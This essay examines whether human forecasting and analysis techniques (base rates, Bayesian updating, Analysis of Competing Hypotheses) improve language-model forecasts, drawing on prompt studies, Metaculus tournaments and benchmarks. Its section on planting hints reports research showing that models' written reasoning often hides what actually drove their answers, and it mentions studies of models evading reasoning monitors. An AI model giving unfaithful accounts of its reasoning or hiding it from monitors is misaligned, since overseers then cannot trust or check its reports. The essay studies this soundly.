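Frequency framing and base rates gave two of the largest improvements, but neither was statistically significant in the main analysis. With 37 comparisons, about two would pass the usual test by luck even if no prompt had any effect, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but they seem to have done it twice. Their table gives the frequency prompt a p-value of 0.128 before correction and 0.774 after it. But the test statistic of −2.56 corresponds to a p-value of 0.010, which a single correction raises to 0.128.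 At 0.128 the result is still not significant, but it is much closer than at 0.774. A simpler analysis, which treated every forecast as independent, did find significant gains from the frequency prompt, the base-rate prompt and one that asked the model to state a general principle first. That analysis is weaker because four models answering the same question are likely to make similar mistakes.

The four models averaged about 0.216 across all the prompts, so an improvement of 0.014 is roughly 6%, about what the human course achieved in its weakest year. Chance could move each estimate by about 0.011 in either direction. A very large benefit from any of these prompts is therefore unlikely, but the better ones could still help models as much as training helps people.

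The last two prompts in the table made the forecasts worse by well more than chance would explain. Without them, the models scored only about 0.034 better than always forecasting 50%, and either prompt removed nearly all of that advantage.

Schoenegger and colleagues then tested 18 longer prompts and added two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which are trained to write out long hidden reasoning before they answer. A prompt combining the more promising human techniques changed the score by −0.009, which was not significant. The base-rate and step-by-step instructions had each improved the score by 0.011 alone, but combining them brought no improvement. The longer prompts also had an advantage, because the researchers had built them from techniques that did well on the same 100 questions. The only significant change in the main analysis was for the worse (+0.023), and came from a prompt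 a superforecaster had written for an earlier study. It required the model to state the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on final odds. The pattern was much the same for the reasoning models as for the others.

These results are limited because all the models date from 2024 and none could search the web. Many of the questions concerned short-term movements in data, such as whether Clermont-Ferrand airport would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. Good reasoning is little help with such a question without a weather forecast. The study also tested most ideas with only one wording, and some of the wordings were poor. The premortem prompt told the model to imagine looking back from a year ahead, though the questions would be settled within weeks. Another promised a tip that fell from $100 for a forecast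 of 0% or 100% to nothing for 50%, which rewards the exaggeration that the Brier score was designed to discourage. A technique may therefore be sound even if a prompt like these fails.

### Why the Bayesian prompt did harm

Bayesian reasoning did surprisingly badly, given that it is the textbook method for combining evidence. The forecaster starts with a prior probability and revises it for each new fact, according to how much more likely that fact is if the event will happen than if it won't. When prompted to use this method, the models made forecasts that were on average 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the plain prompt.

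Forecasts that are bolder without being better informed score worse. When the true chance is 60%, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is about 0.24 for a forecast of 63% and 0.28 for a forecast of 80%.

A model could easily become overconfident by following the Bayesian recipe. Suppose it starts at even odds and lists three facts, each twice as likely to be true if the event will happen as if it won't. If the facts are independent, the odds double three times, to 8 to 1, or 89%. But if all three come from the same news story, they should count only once, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. A forecaster who says 89% when the true chance is 67% can expect a worse score, 0.27 instead of 0.22. The models in this experiment had no search tool, so every "new" fact had to come from the question or from memory. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating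 without being able to do the reasoning.

Boldness can't be the whole story, because the step-by-step prompt made forecasts almost as bold as propose-evaluate-select did, and it did no harm. We can separate the two effects with a little algebra. Let d be a forecast's distance from 50%. A forecast on the right side of 50% scores (0.5 − d)², which is 0.25 − d + d², and one on the wrong side scores 0.25 + d + d². Averaged over many questions, this gives

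Brier score = 0.25 + average of d² − net movement towards the truth,

where the last term counts d as positive when the forecast is on the right side and negative when it is on the wrong side. The d² term is a cost of boldness, whichever side the forecast is on. The published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate how each prompt changed both terms. The scores below are simple averages, so they differ slightly from the main estimates above.

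| Prompt | Added cost of boldness | Added movement towards the truth | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency framing | 0.010 | 0.029 | −0.019 |
| Chain of thought | 0.017 | 0.033 | −0.016 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.027 | 0.002 | +0.025 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |

The Bayesian prompt made the models much bolder, but almost as much in the wrong direction as in the right one. Reasoning step by step also made them bolder, but mostly in the right direction, so it improved forecasts on balance. Propose-evaluate-select moved forecasts away from the truth on balance, possibly because the model had to keep only one of its five answers, and a confident argument can look more promising than a cautious one.

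Some of the movement towards the truth may only be the lean towards "no" that Pratt and colleagues found. The six prompts with the lowest average forecasts all did better than the plain prompt, and the five with the highest all did worse. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 67% of the yes/no questions in the forecasting platform's early 2026 tournament for AI systems ended in "no". The frequency prompt lowered the average forecast by 2.6 points. If 67% of these 100 questions also ended in "no", lowering every plain forecast by that much would improve the score by about 0.006, nearly a third of the frequency prompt's gain in the simple averages. The superforecaster's prompt raised the average forecast to 50%. On the same assumption, raising every plain forecast by as much would worsen the score by about 0.014, most of the 0.016 by which that prompt worsened the simple average.

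### Letting a program write the prompt

If researchers choose poor wordings, a program might find better ones. Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, built a prompt optimizer in 2025 that tried many prompts and kept the best. To avoid waiting for outcomes, he gave each forecast the score it would be expected to get if the probabilities given by Metaculus users were correct. Always saying 50% scores 0, higher is better, and the maximum on his 230 test questions was 38.8.

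The starting prompt already included several techniques people are taught. It contained a news summary and instructions to consider the time remaining, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each outcome. It also included a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The table shows what optimization added for three models.

| Model | Starting prompt | Better of the two optimized prompts |
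|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 | 11.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 21.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 | 18.11 |

The smallest model gained a great deal and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gained nothing. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on having the model argue against and defend its own forecast. They also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, from the same company, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse with them than with the starting prompt. Many of these differences were within the margin of error. Still, they suggest that a prompt can suit one family of models and not another, which would be odd if the prompt taught a generally valid method of reasoning.

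The gain for GPT-4.1 did not appear on live questions. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), which sums up eleven of the platform's analyses, reports that in the autumn 2025 tournament the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the ordinary one. A prompt that moves a model's forecasts closer to a crowd's may not make them more accurate, especially if the crowd's forecasts are out of date. But one season is not decisive, and in the spring 2026 tournament a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself, ahead of some that used newer models.

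The optimizer also offers a partial check on the Bayesian result. In both rounds, the second of which Metaculus published in May 2026, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse than others. Metaculus warns that there were few such prompts, but the same failure occurred with different models, different questions and a news summary in the prompt, so it was probably not due to one particular wording.

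### What successful bot makers do

Metaculus also surveys the people who enter bots in its tournaments. This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment, because the bots differ in many ways at once, but it covers the newest models and live questions. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compares entrants' survey answers with their bots' results in spring 2026. It gives a correlation with the score for each of 33 features, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

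| What the bot or its maker did | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | +0.42 |
| Checked similar questions or prediction markets | +0.34 |
| Collected text directly from web pages | +0.33 |
| Researched sub-questions | +0.24 |
| Estimated base rates explicitly | +0.02 |
| Had the model criticize its own forecast | −0.07 |
| Considered scenarios | −0.10 |
| Put effort into reasoning rather than research | −0.26 |

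None of the 33 was significant after correction for the number of tests. The three habits closest to analyst training (base rates, self-criticism and scenarios) showed almost no relationship with performance. This is weak evidence that they don't work. These three comparisons included only 41 bots, so a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true one from about −0.3 to +0.3. Winners had to fill in the survey to collect their prizes, so they were overrepresented. A maker who ticked "base rates" may have built a careful search for comparable cases or just added one line to a prompt. Metaculus also notes that a method that works well but is easy to do badly will show a low correlation.

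The previous season's survey, from autumn 2025, appears to contradict this one. In announcing its findings, Metaculus claimed that scaffold choices matter much more once everyone uses a leading model. Among prize winners, using explicit base rates had a correlation of 0.38 with the score, and 40% of the top fifteen used them, against 7% of the bottom half. But the 0.38 correlation compares winners with one another, while the spring figure covers winners and losers together, so the spring survey is not a clear failure to replicate the autumn one. Results from such small groups also vary a lot. The correlation between hours spent on development and the score was 0.08 in autumn and 0.32 in spring.

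There is better evidence that scaffolds as a whole matter. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat simple bots running the same models by 5 to 11 points a question. The leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth nine months of progress. That estimate is probably too high, because luck usually contributes to the scores of the top five bots in any tournament. But the best simple bot's rank has also fallen, from 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

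The two surveys are compatible if most of a scaffold's value comes from things other than analytic instructions. Winning bots in autumn 2025 called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others, and used more sources. In spring, too, the stronger correlations were mostly with choice of model and information search. A bot that checks a prediction market gets other forecasters' judgments, which can improve its score without improving its reasoning.

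### Why the instructions do so little

Perhaps the models already do what the prompt asks. A capable model may think of base rates without a reminder, as an experienced analyst would. If so, instructions should help weak models more than strong ones. Wilson's results for GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 fit this, and Metaculus reports from its other research that prompts matter less for stronger models. Other results fit less well. In Wilson's tests, o4-mini improved with the optimized prompts although it is a reasoning model, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with them although its reasoning mode was off. In the 38-prompt study, the reasoning models responded much like the older, non-reasoning models.

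Results from newer models in the spring 2026 tournament give this explanation some support. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. Both bots in a pair used the same model and prompt, but one was set to reason more before answering, and it did better in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points on the higher setting and 4.6 on the standard one. The extra reasoning evidently helped these models without any new advice about how to reason. The scores don't show whether they used it to look for base rates or for something else.

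Another possibility is that the models lack the failing that the lesson corrects. The overconfidence warning is a good test, because we can estimate how overconfident the models were without it. The plain prompt scored about 0.22 and its average d² was 0.036, so by the formula above its net movement towards the truth was 0.066. If we multiply every forecast's distance from 50% by a factor k, the score becomes

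0.25 + 0.036k² − 0.066k.

This is lowest when k is about 0.9, so the ideal correction would have moved forecasts only a tenth of the way back to 50% and improved the score by less than 0.001. Overall, the models had almost no overconfidence for the warning to correct, unlike the NATO officials, who were overconfident enough to do worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The same calculation for the Bayesian prompt gives a k of about 0.54. Its forecasts were nearly twice as far from 50% as they should have been, so in this case the instruction caused overconfidence. The calculation applies to 2024 models without access to news, and the warning might well help a model that has just read ten articles supporting the same outcome.

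The remaining explanation is that a model can imitate a technique without doing the work it requires. A person who learns to use comparison classes finds comparable cases and counts them. A model without a search tool can only produce a frequency that sounds right. That frequency may be good if the training text covered such cases well, but the instruction doesn't lead the model to count any new cases. This is the best available explanation for the results of the Bayesian prompt, which asked models for a series of updates when they had no new information.

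It is still unclear whether telling a model to use base rates improves its forecasts. The question matters most for this technique because, of all the principles in the human training, using comparison classes has the strongest case for helping. An experiment could settle it by testing the same model with a plain prompt, a prompt that tells it to think of the base rate, and a prompt that includes a correct count of past cases. If only the count helped, developers should spend their effort on finding comparable cases. If neither the instruction nor the count helped, the model was probably already using the base rate.

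## Explicit reasoning: laying out hypotheses, and whether the written reasons are the real ones

An analyst who writes out her reasoning may reach a better answer, and a colleague who reads it may find a mistake. Scratch notes can help her and be useless to anyone else, while a clear report written after she has made up her mind can help her readers without improving her answer. Telling the models of 2024 to reason step by step did little or nothing to improve their forecasts. Their written reasoning could still help people check those forecasts, but only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced them.

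### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known structured techniques in intelligence work. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, developed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes and explain away the rest. The current version has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, called hypotheses.
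2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rate each item's consistency with each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis, ignore the positive ones, and prefer the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero.
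6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

The analyst rates one item against every hypothesis before moving to the next item, which makes it harder to build a case for a favourite hypothesis. The analyst ignores the positive ratings because evidence that fits the favourite often fits its rivals equally well, so a long list of consistent facts may prove nothing.

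Suppose a hospital's computers fail, and an analyst thinks the cause was either an attack (H1) or a faulty software update (H2). No ransom demand has arrived, the backups are intact, and the failure began in working hours. Each of these facts is slightly more likely after a faulty update. But the analyst also finds in a log that someone abroad used an administrator's account an hour before the failure, which is five times as likely if there was an attack as if there was a faulty update. The last column of the table gives each item's likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing it under H1 divided by the chance under H2.

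| Evidence | Attack (H1) | Faulty update (H2) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ransom demand | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Backups intact | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Began in working hours | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Administrator's account used from abroad | +2 | −2 | 5 |
| Sum of negative ratings, or product of ratios | −3 | −2 | 2.56 |

ACH ranks the faulty update first, because its score of −2 is closer to zero than −3. Multiplying the ratios gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.56. If the hypotheses were equally likely at the start and the items are independent, the odds are 2.56 to 1 in favour of an attack, or a probability of 72%.

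The matrix records the login as a −2 against the faulty update. Because −2 is the lowest rating available, two weak items are enough to cancel the login, when it should take about seven. The analyst could avoid this error by rating the weak items 0, reasoning that a ratio of 0.8 is nearly neutral, and would then choose the attack under ACH. But the instructions don't specify how far from neutral a ratio must be to count as "inconsistent".

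Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show how much can depend on this. Three analysts agree that five items count slightly against explanation A and that three items count more heavily against explanation B. All three give A a total of −5. An analyst who uses −2 freely gives B −6 and prefers A, one who uses it sparingly gives B −3 and prefers B, and one in between gives B −5 and has a tie. (The article attaches the verdicts to the wrong analysts, but the sums are clear.)

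ACH also has no step for base rates. If only one in ten failures like the hospital's comes from an attack, the starting odds of an attack are 1 to 9. The final odds are then 2.56 to 9, a probability of about 22%. The faulty update would be the more likely cause after all, but because of the base rate, which the matrix doesn't include.

### A trial with fifty analysts

The best evidence on whether ACH improves accuracy comes from an experiment with fifty British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Mandel and colleagues report the probabilities the analysts gave, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes how the same analysts reached their conclusions. The researchers randomly chose half of the analysts to take a half-day ACH course and then use the technique on a puzzle. The others worked on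 the puzzle however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The puzzle concerned a captured man from a region with four tribes, the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts received twelve facts about him and the share of each tribe that had each characteristic. For example, he was under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo but 10% of the Acanda and Bango. To find the answer, one multiplies each tribe's share of the population by the chances of the twelve facts for that tribe. Assuming the facts are independent within each tribe, he has a 46% chance of being Conda, 31% of being Dengo, 15% of being Bango and 8% of being Acanda.

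ACH did not help analysts find the right tribe. Nine of the 25 who used it rated the Conda, the correct answer, most likely, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave a conclusion. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained group's by 21, while random numbers would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the plausible range runs from ACH being 2 points better to 11 points worse. The trial therefore doesn't establish that ACH lowers accuracy, but it makes a large benefit on this kind of problem unlikely.

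The analysts' probabilities were also incoherent. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the ACH group, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100% reduced the average error by about a third and left almost no gap between the groups. The ACH group's extra error therefore came mainly from rating everything too likely, much as Friedman's NATO officials too readily believed whatever statement they saw.

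There were much clearer differences in how the two groups worked.

| What the analyst did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all twelve facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched the preceding analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

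Ignoring the population shares is a serious mistake in this puzzle. An analyst who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but ignored the shares would give the Acanda a 36% chance and the Conda 33%, so she would choose the Acanda, who make up only a twentieth of the population.

ACH did make analysts better at recognizing useful evidence. Their ratings of how informative each fact was correlated 0.68 on average with the calculated values, compared with 0.17 in the untrained group. In the untrained group, analysts who rated evidence better were also more accurate, but the ACH users who rated it best were hardly more accurate than other ACH users. Mandel and colleagues did not expect this finding and want others to try to replicate it. They tentatively suggest that ACH directs analysts' attention to each piece of evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining the pieces.

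The rule can't be the whole explanation, because only five of the 25 analysts relied on inconsistent evidence alone. Nineteen also counted the positive ratings, despite their training. The experiment therefore measured ACH as newly trained analysts practise it, and Dhami and colleagues accept that it still needs testing as designed.

Defenders of ACH can also object that real intelligence problems don't come with a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages. Both articles argue that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That reasonably defends the findings on combining evidence, but real analysts sometimes fail to think of the right explanation at all. The puzzle supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not measure the benefit of having to list alternatives. Earlier studies of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias are also inconclusive. In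 a 24-person study by Lehner and colleagues, ACH reduced the bias only in participants without analytic experience.

### The audit trail

Another defence of ACH is that its value lies in the record it leaves. A supervisor can use the matrix to see which evidence the analyst considered, question a single rating and ask what would follow if that rating changed. Without a matrix, she may have only a conclusion and some paragraphs supporting it. On this view, ACH could be worth using even if it never improved the analyst's first answer.

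The experiment gives reason to doubt the quality of the written record. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that didn't match their own final matrices, so a supervisor checking those matrices would have been checking reasoning that did not lead to the answer. Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently, and Dhami and colleagues point out that such inconsistency makes it hard to find the source of an error.

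But the researchers could detect the nine mismatches only because they had matrices to compare with the conclusions. All 16 untrained analysts in the comparison were consistent, though these were the ones who had chosen to use some kind of scoring rule. The other nine untrained analysts left nothing the researchers could check this way. A matrix can therefore be a poor explanation of how an analyst reached her conclusion and still be a useful check on it, if someone compares the two.

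Some supporters of explicit reasoning want the record to reach the decision-maker too. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes a system that scores rival explanations of a complex event and commits to one only if its score passes a threshold, which is higher when acting on a wrong explanation would do more harm. If no explanation passes, the system reports which ones remain plausible, why none is good enough, and what evidence would distinguish them. In a cyberattack, for example, settling on an explanation early is especially dangerous because the attacker may have planted clues to make investigators blame someone else. The proposal is conceptual, and it has a limitation that critics of diagnostic checklists would recognize. The system builds its explanations from a list of possible causes that people supply, so it can't propose a cause that is neither on the list nor a combination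 of listed causes.

### Structured techniques given to models

A language model can fill in a large matrix in seconds, but doing so may not improve its answers. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before the Action* on 988 cases with HypoArena, a benchmark they published in July. They used AI agents to remove the conclusions from finished documents such as research papers, reports on computer failures and official accident investigations. Fifteen models then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating, with evidence or a plan for testing them.

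Each model answered both directly and by using structured techniques, which it chose from a library of twelve that included ACH, structured brainstorming and building a chronology. It passed the results of each technique on to the next. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair twice, once in each order. Zhong and colleagues converted the results into ratings centred on 1,500. The table shows six of the fifteen models.

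| Model | Rating when answering directly | Rating with structured techniques | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,308 | 1,396 | +88 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1,435 | 1,461 | +27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,645 | 1,652 | +7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,623 | 1,629 | +6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,537 | 1,493 | −44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,643 | 1,586 | −58 |

At the extremes, the share of comparisons that Kimi K2.5 won rose from 12% to 21%, while Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 72% to 57%. But weak models did not consistently gain more than strong ones, and the average change across all fifteen models was almost exactly zero.

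That average combines opposite results from two groups of fields. In finance, computer failures and accident investigation, the techniques raised ratings by about 25 points on average, and eleven of the fifteen models improved. In biomedicine, machine learning and social science, they lowered ratings by about 25 points, and twelve of the fifteen got worse. The benchmark calls for one main hypothesis in the scientific fields and allows any number in the others. This may explain the difference, since techniques for finding alternatives should help more where a wider range of alternatives earns credit. But the fields differ in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test.

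Zhong and colleagues inspected some of the models' intermediate work and found that a model could produce several promising hypotheses and then leave most of them out of its final answer. Similarly, some of the human analysts' conclusions in the ACH trial did not use what they had written. A program could prevent models from omitting hypotheses by carrying every one into the final report, or by requiring a reason for each one the model drops.

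HypoArena can't show whether structured techniques help models find the truth. It entered the hypotheses from the original documents as an anonymous competitor, and three models beat those hypotheses on average when answering directly. In accident investigation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rated higher than the hypotheses drawn from the investigators' reports. A good list of possible causes is useful at the start of an investigation, but it can be rated above the findings without containing the real cause. The benchmark also can't isolate the effect of ACH, because the models chose their own techniques.

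Murder mysteries have known answers, so they allow a more direct test of accuracy. Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, gave ten models a procedure called PRISM, based on the methods of criminal investigators and intelligence analysts. The models had to identify the culprit from a list of suspects. All ten models, large and small, were more accurate with PRISM than with general-purpose reasoning strategies. Some of the improvement came from filtering out irrelevant information, and 89% of the rest came from the stage that organizes the analysis around the hypotheses.

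This is the best evidence so far that an investigator's way of organizing clues can improve a model's answers. But it comes from fictional murder puzzles with a short list of suspects and the clues in the text. The puzzles, from a benchmark called MuSR, follow a template in which the murderer has the means, motive and opportunity and the innocent suspect lacks one of them. Organizing evidence by suspect fits such puzzles unusually well, whereas an intelligence analyst's list of suspects may not include the culprit.

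A much smaller test suggests that prescribed steps can also lead a model to miss hypotheses. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) asked GPT-4 to uncover a fictional terrorist plot from ten documents. When it followed steps modelled on human analysis, it found nine relevant facts but only three of the fifteen hypotheses in the answer key. It found six facts and ten hypotheses when it was free to develop hypotheses in its own way. Novice human workers in an earlier study of the same kind of task had found 17 facts but only four hypotheses. GPT-4 is an old model and the test used a single set of documents, so this is weak evidence, but it does show why it matters which part of the work a procedure is supposed to improve.

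Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin's *Evidence Matrix Reasoning* describes a forecasting system that comes close to automating ACH. A model lists warning signs that would distinguish the possible outcomes. It rates how strongly each sign points towards or away from each outcome, then how clearly each of ten news articles shows each sign. The program multiplies these ratings, gives more weight to signs that separate the outcomes well, adds up a score for each outcome and picks the highest. Unlike ACH, the system counts evidence for an outcome as well as evidence against it.

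Aperstein and colleagues have not yet published full results, but their scoring formula has two weaknesses. It adds up the ratings of all ten articles, so an event covered by several articles can count several times. It also leaves out the base rate, though they plan to report their main results on cases where events departed from the recent pattern, where this omission does the least harm. Their paper also cites Dhami and colleagues as finding that ACH reduces bias when people apply it rigorously, but that 2019 experiment found mixed evidence on bias and no gain in accuracy.

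The design does prevent the answer from contradicting the matrix, a problem the human analysts had, because the program calculates the answer from the matrix. Anyone can change a rating and see how the result changes. But the model still supplies the ratings, and the matrix doesn't show why the model rated an article 0.8 instead of 0.3.

### Learned reasoning and prescribed reasoning

Developers reward reasoning models for correct answers, so the models learn whatever steps tend to produce those answers. These steps may include listing alternatives or checking an earlier conclusion. A prescribed procedure instead requires the same steps on every problem, whether or not they help.

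HypoArena partly compares built-in reasoning with structured techniques, since every model in it was already using built-in reasoning when it answered directly. Adding the structured techniques brought no improvement on average. The murder mysteries show that a well-chosen structure can still add something that general-purpose strategies miss, so it is probably more useful for a developer to ask what the model omits without added structure.

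A prescribed procedure also makes reasoning easier to check, because it produces the same kind of record each time and a reviewer knows where to find the rejected hypotheses. Training that rewards only correct answers does not particularly encourage a model to write reasoning that people can follow or that reflects how it reached the answer.

### Planting a hint

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. We can't normally check this by reading the reasoning, because a plausible argument looks the same whether it produced the answer or came afterwards. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by introducing an influence they know about. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

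Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 60 of those cases, so it seems to disclose the hint in 30% of its switches. But models often vary their answers from one attempt to the next. If 40 of the switches would have happened anyway, the hint caused only 160, and the model disclosed it in 60 of those, or about 38%. Without this correction, the test would make models look less faithful than they are.

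Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they made A the correct option in every sample question in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the pattern, the model described this as ordinary football, but when the pattern favoured "implausible", it associated the phrase with a different sport.

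*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether written reasoning was faithful in two later models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some questions came with an openly stated hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. Others had the hint in attached data. When a hint changed either model's answer, the model's reasoning usually didn't mention it. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of openness.

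These experiments can prove that a particular account is incomplete, but a good result doesn't prove that a model's accounts are complete in general, because the model might mention every planted hint and still leave out influences that nobody thought to plant. For example, the models in earlier forecasting studies tended to answer "no", and a model with this tendency could explain each of its forecasts by citing the news without mentioning the tendency.

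The hints were also very easy to use, since a model can copy an answer from the question without writing anything out. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning that the model needs to compute it. On problems too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the models tested struggled to hide what they were doing from a second system that read their reasoning. This is a good reason to trust a long calculation more than a paragraph defending an opinion.

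Forecasts and assessments often fall on the less reassuring side of this distinction. The models in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment forecast almost as well without step-by-step reasoning, so they evidently did not need most of it. Newer models did better in Metaculus' tests when they had more room to reason, so at least some of their reasoning must have affected the answer, but the tests don't show which of the stated reasons did. The problem may not shrink as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's written reasoning is less useful for working out what it is doing.

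### People also give reasons that were not the cause

Human explanations are an imperfect standard for judging a model's. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had any effect when the researchers asked about it. The position of the stockings was a planted cause, much like the position of the correct answers in Turpin and colleagues' prompts.

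People will even explain choices that they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Most participants did not notice the switch, and many cited features of the rejected face as their reasons. They had no motive to deceive anyone, and seem to have worked out a likely reason as an observer would.

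An analyst's written justification may therefore be no more faithful than a model's. But institutions have other reasons to trust an analyst, such as her record of past judgments and her ability to answer a colleague's questions. A model may have no comparable record on the kind of assessment it is making, and its answers to questions about its reasoning could also be made up after the fact.

An analyst can't forget a piece of evidence, but we can run a model again without it as many times as we like. In the hospital example, a model might give an attack a 72% chance and cite the foreign login as its main reason. The three weak items alone imply a chance of about 34%. A reviewer can remove the login from the file, run the model repeatedly, and see whether its estimate falls to anywhere near 34%. If the estimate stays near 72%, the login was not what led the model to suspect an attack.

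## Practice with scored feedback

Scored feedback shows an analyst how her earlier judgments turned out, which instructions and written procedures don't do. Analysts get very little of it. An estimate of another country's weapons programme may take years to prove right or wrong, or may never be settled. Other forecasts are too vague to score, as were about a fifth of the Canadian intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes studied. Analysts also make too few forecasts. The Canadians each made only about 100 scorable ones over several years. If events an analyst rates at 70% really happen only 60% of the time, she needs about 80 forecasts at that level before the gap stands out clearly from luck.

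A weather forecaster can learn the outcomes of 80 forecasts in a season. American forecasters have published probabilities of rain since the 1960s, and in the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that the probabilities closely matched how often it rained. Frequent scoring may not fully explain this, because weather forecasters also have good physical models and face nearly the same question every day.

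Knowing the outcomes may not be enough to improve forecasts. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve* (Kacholia, 2025) describes a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast college football games in four weekly sessions. Those who learned only the results did not improve. Another group also saw how its stated probabilities compared with how often the events happened. Its calibration improved, but its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones (resolution) sometimes declined. Feedback on resolution did not meaningfully improve resolution.

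### One training step

A language model can get far more feedback than any analyst. Its training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff, so it can forecast them even when people already know the outcomes. Developers can collect thousands of questions about these events, supply news from before a chosen forecast date, and score the model's forecasts immediately.

Halawi and colleagues used an early version of this idea in 2024. As Kacholia recounts, they trained GPT-4 to imitate the reasoning behind its most successful past forecasts. With news search and averaging, their system had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). Reinforcement learning also uses the unsuccessful forecasts, making similar answers less likely.

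In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. In their main algorithms, the model answers each question several times, and the answers differ because it chooses words partly at random. Each answer's reward is minus its Brier score. One version subtracts the average reward for the question from each answer's reward, then adjusts the parameters to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

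Suppose four answers to one question give probabilities of 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The table shows how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average, if such events happen 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.255 | +0.245 | −0.055 |
| 50% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.025 |
| 60% | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.035 |
| 80% | +0.195 | −0.305 | −0.005 |

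If a single event with a correct probability of 60% happens, the algorithm favours the 80% answer most. The 60% answer scores best only on average over many similar events, so the method needs a great many questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) applies the same procedure to a larger model, with four answers per event, 32 events at a time, and the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score.

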